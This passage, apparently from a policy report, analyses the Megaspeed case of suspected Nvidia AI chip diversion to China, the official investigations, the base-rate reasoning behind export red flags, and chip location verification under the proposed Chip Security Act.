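Whether the rental was lawful also depends on who owned Megaspeed and the chips. US investigators are looking at Megaspeed's ownership as well as at possible smuggling. If its real parent is Chinese, its purchases since late 2023 needed licenses under the headquarters test, even if every chip is still in Malaysia. The same applies to any chips that Apex owned instead of renting. Even an accurate physical count of the chips would not detect either violation.

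Lawful rental can explain what Megaspeed has done with its chips so far, but it won't be enough after February 17, 2027, when the new license requirement extends to existing data centers.

#### Physical diversion

Diversion would explain why inspectors saw so few chips, why two data center operators had none, and why Megaspeed kept buying. But all of this evidence concerns chips that someone failed to see in Malaysia. No public report appears to trace any of Megaspeed's chips by serial number to a data center in China. According to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), the records of the $13.3 billion in deals do not show that the hardware reached China.

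Nvidia's statement that it found substantially all of the chips is the best evidence against large-scale diversion, if its teams had a complete list and opened the boxes. Even then, "substantially all" could exclude, for example, 2% of the 136,000 chips. That would be 2,720 chips worth about $92 million, far more than the value of the shipments in most US smuggling cases where agents have seized chips.

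Different explanations may also be true of different chips. Megaspeed could be running some for Alibaba and storing others, and a few thousand could have gone to Shenzhen. On the public evidence, slow installation and rental together explain most of what inspectors and reporters found, without anyone having moved 50,000 chips unnoticed. They are a reasonable first guess about most of the stock, but that doesn't justify ending the search for the rest.

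### Why "insufficient evidence" is not clearance

The February 2026 decision concerned one person and possible offences under Singapore law. The police didn't find that the declarations were true or that the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Most of the records that could have settled either point were abroad.

A lack of evidence means much less when investigators couldn't get the relevant records. In a hypothetical group of 100 executives under similar suspicion, half are guilty. If the police have every record they need, they might fail to find enough evidence against all 50 innocent executives and 10 of the guilty ones, so about 17 percent of the people they let go would be guilty. If the important records are in other countries, they might fail against 40 of the guilty ones, and the share rises to 44 percent. The same official finding would be reassuring in the first case but nearly uninformative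 in the second, because 50 percent of the executives were guilty to begin with.

The decision doesn't suggest guilt either. The police warned Huang for giving inaccurate information about her own role, which people do for many reasons. Her role is relevant to who controlled Megaspeed, but accounts of it differ. Singapore's ministry calls her one of the company's key controllers. In about August 2026, Nvidia's general counsel told a White House official that she was "not as important" there as she claimed, according to a person familiar with the call. Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025.

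### The blacklisting of November 2026

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex, to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in the diversion of advanced chips. That wording could cover a company that has never diverted anything. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

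The timing of the listing probably reflects politics more than new evidence. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that lawmakers had been pressing Commerce to act, that one senator had proposed a 30-day deadline, and that the Treasury secretary had publicly blamed the commerce secretary for the delay. President Trump said the commerce secretary had been careful not to upset China. So we can't infer from Megaspeed's absence from the list for more than a year that officials thought it innocent, or from its addition that they have found chips in China.

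Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the listing's wording blocks chips made outside the US, because BIS left out a footnote that usually makes this explicit. BIS says such exports are now unlawful. The dispute may not matter much in practice, since the new rule already requires a license for most sales of AI chips to these three countries.

### Inquiries still open

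The Justice Department's criminal investigation of Megaspeed continues. In their joint statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments cited 17 defendants charged in six chip smuggling investigations, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*. Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, which is not the focus of the inquiry. Attorney General Todd Blanche said they had found no evidence that Nvidia or its chief executive had committed a crime, but his statement doesn't cover Megaspeed.

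Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24 that his country's investigation was also continuing, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Malaysia has stepped up its inquiries into AI chips and is the best placed of the three countries to find out what is in the warehouses, but its poor records of chip customers will make that harder. It does not seem to have made any findings on Megaspeed public.

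### What a count of the chips could settle

Megaspeed announced on November 12 that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and to verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). No results appear to be public yet.

A convincing count would have to start from a list of serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, including those for the partner sales that Nvidia's earlier count missed. The counters would need to open the boxes and visit all the sites at about the same time, so that nobody could show them the same servers twice. The law firm works for Megaspeed, which could keep an unfavorable result confidential, so the investigators would want their own people there.

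A count that found every chip would nearly rule out physical diversion, since few smugglers would bring chips back from China. A count that came up short would be harder to interpret, because Megaspeed could have lawfully sold some chips to another Malaysian company before the November rule, and the end of its contract with Bridge Data Centers would have forced it to move others. Anyone claiming that a missing chip was diverted would need a sales contract or transport record for it.

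Nvidia may eventually be able to check some of this remotely. On November 30 it said it would require cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. It gave no start date, and CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to identify a building but accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China. However, a chip has to be switched on to report its location, so someone would still have to look inside the boxes.

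## How much a shipment-based indicator proves

US officials began investigating Megaspeed because its chip shipments looked suspicious. The chance that such a suspicion is right depends on how good the red flag is and how common diversion is among the shipments officials look at. If diversion is rare, even a good flag will mostly pick out honest buyers.

### From a flag to a probability

The *base rate* is the share of all shipments that smugglers divert. The *detection rate* is the share of diverted shipments that raise a given flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent shipments that raise it. Together they determine the flag's *predictive value*, which is the share of flagged shipments that are in fact diverted:

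predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

In an invented example, smugglers divert 1 percent of 10,000 shipments, or 100. The flag appears on 80 percent of those, or 80. It also appears on 5 percent of the 9,900 innocent shipments, or 495. Of the 575 flagged shipments, 80 are diverted, so the predictive value is about 14 percent. About six out of seven flags are false leads, even though the flag is 16 times as likely to appear on a diverted shipment as on an innocent one.

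Now suppose officials run an independent second test on the flagged shipments, and a positive result is ten times as likely for diverted goods as for innocent ones, say 90 percent versus 9 percent. That leaves 72 diverted shipments and about 45 innocent ones, and the predictive value rises to about 62 percent. But the second test wrongly clears eight diverted shipments, in addition to the 20 that were never flagged.

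Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. This is a second test of their suspicion, and largely independent of the first, because a tracker records where a crate goes regardless of why officials chose it. The tracker stops being useful if somebody finds it or unpacks the servers.

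The results are very sensitive to the base rate. The table uses the same two invented tests throughout.

| Share of all shipments diverted | Diverted share after the first flag | Diverted share after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% |
| 1% | 14% | 62% |
| 5% | 46% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

Nobody knows which row describes AI chips. With smuggling estimates in the hundreds of thousands of chips a year, the base rate for sales to new companies in Southeast Asia could be well above 1 percent. For sales to a large American cloud company, it is probably far lower. The same flag would then justify an immediate inspection of the new company but only a quick phone call to the cloud company.

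### Flags that share a cause

The second test raises the predictive value to 62 percent only if it is independent of the first among both diverted and innocent shipments. Within each group, a positive result on one test must not make a positive result on the other more likely.

Being a new company, buying through a distributor and having an address in Southeast Asia don't meet this condition, because all three can easily be true of a legitimate cloud company.

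Suppose the first flag in the example is a new buyer and the second is a purchase through a distributor. Across all shipments, the distributor flag might be ten times more common on diverted goods than on innocent ones. But most new buyers use distributors, so the second flag is less informative about shipments that BIS has already flagged. If it appears on 80 percent of the diverted shipments in that group and 70 percent of the innocent ones, 64 diverted and about 347 innocent shipments remain, and the predictive value rises only from 14 to 16 percent. An official who treated the two flags as independent would put it at 62 percent.

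Separate investigators can also rely on the same evidence. If a journalist, a think tank and a BIS specialist all find a company in the same Malaysian customs records, they have one piece of evidence between them, and a mistake in the records would mislead all three.

### Smugglers can read the guidance too

Smugglers can also learn from the published red flags what to avoid. Suppose they improve their paperwork and the detection rate falls from 80 to 30 percent. Officials would then flag 30 diverted shipments and 495 innocent ones, so about 6 percent of the flagged shipments would be diverted.

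Honest companies also read the guidance. If they fix their websites and register proper business addresses, the false-alarm rate might fall from 5 to 2 percent, leaving 198 innocent shipments flagged. The predictive value would recover to 13 percent, almost what it was before anyone adapted. BIS would see little change in how often its flags were right, even though they now missed 70 of the 100 diverted shipments instead of 20.

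### Shipments, buyers or chips

The predictive value also depends on whether officials count shipments, buyers or chips. Suppose they flag 100 shipments. Ninety go to 90 different honest companies and contain eight chips each. The other ten contain 1,000 chips each and go to a single shell buyer, which sends all the chips to China. Diversion then accounts for 10 percent of the flagged shipments, about 1 percent of the buyers and 93 percent of the chips.

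The number of buyers is the best measure of how many innocent companies come under suspicion. The number of chips is a better guide to how much computing power China gains, though newer chips should count for more. Shipments are the easiest to count from customs records, but a smuggler can turn one diverted shipment into 20 by splitting an order.

Published findings often mix units. C4ADS reports the number of shipments through Southeast Asia, the number of chips bought by universities, and the dollar value of one company's imports, so its results can't be added together.

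### What BIS would need to record

Official records don't supply any of the numbers in the formula.

| Quantity | What somebody would have to count | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Diverted shipments in a random sample | Published results of random checks |
| Detection rate | Diverted shipments with and without the flag | Most diverted shipments that raised no flag |
| False-alarm rate | Innocent shipments with the flag, out of all innocent shipments | The flags behind each favorable rating, and the number of innocent shipments nobody checked |
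| Overlap between flags | Every flag on every shipment checked | The specialists' analysis, which they didn't keep |

The published ratings can't fill these gaps because specialists chose which shipments to check. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General also found in its May audit that the specialists' inconsistent methods hinder the trend analysis that BIS's targeting guide recommends.

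BIS could estimate the detection rate by checking a random sample of shipments that raised no flag. In the invented example, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged shipments are diverted. If officers visited 400 at random, they would have a 43 percent chance of finding no diversion. If they found none, BIS could say with 95 percent confidence that smugglers had diverted fewer than about 70 of the unflagged shipments. If it had also followed up every flag and found the 80 diverted shipments among them, it could conclude that the flag had caught at least about half of all diversion.

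That is a fairly imprecise result for 400 visits, more than a fifth of the checks BIS completed in fiscal year 2025. For AI chips, BIS could learn more from each visit by sampling chips instead of shipments. It would draw serial numbers at random from the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, then send officers to find those chips. A buyer with 10,000 chips would have a thousand times as many entries in the draw as a buyer with ten. Once an officer had reached the right data hall, checking the neighboring servers would take little extra time.

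The sales records would have to be complete, which they weren't in Megaspeed's case. BIS would also need to record each buyer's flags before the visit, so that the result couldn't influence what the specialist remembered, and report refused visits separately. Even then, some of the buyers that passed could have been wrongly cleared.

### Evidence from outside the buyer's paperwork

A useful second test relies on something the buyer can't easily write or edit. The three most promising kinds of evidence answer different questions.

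| Evidence | What a bad result shows | Possible innocent cause | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and rack capacity | The declared site can't run the servers | The grid connection is late | A buyer with enough power that diverts the servers anyway |
| Serial-number count | Particular chips are absent | Resale, repair or a move to another site | Chips that leave after the visit |
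| Location reports from the chips | A chip is not confirmed near its declared site | A chip is switched off, or its network is slow | A Chinese customer using the chip remotely |

Power and rack capacity are the only evidence in the table that is available before the servers ship, when officials can still stop them. A serial-number count is the strongest evidence of where the chips are on a particular day. Smugglers have been known to cover Nvidia's labels, so officers should read the serial numbers electronically from running machines where they can.

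CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, examines ways to verify a chip's location after export. The researchers compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, as one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explains in an interview with Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*). Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria.

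The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and pings. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But the researchers still want inspectors to follow up on the leads, and they warn that location verification has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

### How a chip's location can be checked by ping

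Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be just across the border in Johor. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the chip replies in 3 milliseconds, it is within 450 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in China.

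A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or in Johor on a congested network. Pings are therefore more useful for clearing honest buyers than for showing diversion, unless several landmark servers narrow down the location or one near Shenzhen gets a fast reply.

A chip can also go silent for innocent reasons, such as being in a box, under repair or offline. In another invented example, a system tracks 100,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 500 of them and cut them off from the internet. If 2 percent of the other 99,500 are silent for innocent reasons, the system will list 2,490 silent chips, of which only about one in five will have been diverted. Inspectors would still have to visit, but they would have far fewer places to go than before.

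A determined smuggler might also fake a good result. The chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored on it. According to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, someone with physical access might be able to extract this key. Another device in Johor could then respond in the chip's place while the real chip was in China. The paper proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, this method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy.

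### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs in data centers. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers itself after delivery.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* describes an earlier stage of Nvidia's tracking software. The customer installs the software, which reports the chips' condition and inventory. According to Reuters, it can also use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate the chips' location about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation.

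The new requirement has large gaps as a test for diversion. Nvidia has not said which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that the signed reports used by Fleet Intelligence work only on the Blackwell generation and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Most of the chips named in the US criminal cases were older A100s, H100s and H200s. A rule for foreign cloud companies wouldn't have applied to Alan Hao Hsu, who told Lenovo that his end user was in the United States.

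### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a broader measure that would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The original 2025 bill gave exporters 180 days to start verifying locations, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee's March 2026 version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

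As of early December 2026 the bill is not law, but its chances are good. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, note that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the defense bill by October. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on December 3 to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. Scott then opened a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

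#### Whether it can be done

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request for comment.

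The technical evidence supports Foster. Developers have demonstrated ping-based verification on H100s. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only need to update the chips' firmware, and that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. CSET expects the cost to be manageable but "non-trivial". None of this shows the system would withstand a well-funded smuggler who has the chips.

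#### Whether it creates a backdoor

Nvidia has also objected to putting backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids them, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. This rebuts the claim that the bill would force Nvidia to build one, but any new software that communicates with outside servers still needs to be secure.

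#### Whether location matters

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. That is correct, and more accurate location tracking would not show which. But investigators would still benefit from knowing that the chip is in Singapore.

#### Whether the requirement would be strict enough

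The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including company attestations, facility inspections and pings. These would provide very different evidence. A company that lies on its end-use statement can lie again in an attestation, so the attestation would add almost nothing.

Inspections could also be weak. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version calls for "periodic" on-site audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the concern is sound and also applies to BIS's own announced visits. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the rules.

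CSET recommends letting companies try different methods first. It also wants one organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Without that, a lawful sale from one Malaysian company to another could look like diversion, and each owner could blame the next for a missing chip.

### From diverted chips to a hidden training project

Missing chips can also raise the larger suspicion that somebody is secretly gathering hardware to train a powerful AI model. Even if officials are sure that smugglers diverted the chips, this suspicion is correct only if one operator controls enough of them, uses them to train a large model instead of running existing ones, and conceals the project.

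Each step in the inference from a suspicious shipment to a hidden training project lowers the probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, there is a 62 percent chance that a shipment was diverted. If it was, there is a 10 percent chance that the chips joined a large cluster, and if they did, a 50 percent chance that the cluster is for a hidden training project. The chance that the shipment supports such a project is then about 3 percent.

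A common reason the chain breaks is that chips are resold in small lots. A gray-market dealer might sell 2,000 chips to 100 customers, about 20 each. Similarly, C4ADS traced 56 chips to Chinese universities and institutes, which got them through suppliers without credentials and as part of much larger contracts. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry, so what they do with the chips may matter, but they would struggle to train a leading model with so few.

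EU law presumes that an AI model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a large training run. Even if all 56 chips were H100s in one room, they would need about 14 years to reach that level, while ten thousand H100s would need about a month.

Tavenner equates the estimated flow of smuggled chips into China in 2024 and 2025 to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. That flow could support a very large project if one operator controlled all of it, but not if dealers scattered the chips among thousands of customers. But a buyer could collect chips from many dealers over time, so small shipments don't rule out a hidden project. Investigators would have to look for where the chips were being gathered.

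A large purchase supports the suspicion when one operator gets thousands of chips of the same generation and fast networking equipment to connect them, and has a site with enough power. The suspicion grows if the operator has no visible customers and won't explain what the machines are for. In the invented example, if the chance that the chips joined a large cluster rises from 10 to 80 percent, and the chance that the cluster is for hidden training rises from 50 to 60 percent, the final probability rises from 3 to about 30 percent.

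How much a diverted shipment proves depends on the buyer. The $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case would have held around 16,000 chips, at about $31,000 per chip. That is enough for a serious training run if one company received them all. But the servers were allegedly for "customers" in China, and prosecutors haven't said publicly how many. Even a single company could have bought them to run a chatbot, or to train a model that it later released openly while concealing only where the chips came from.

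A secret training project doesn't need diverted chips either. Its operator could rent computing power in Malaysia through an intermediary, or use legally bought chips. In both cases, every chip could be at the location listed in its export papers.
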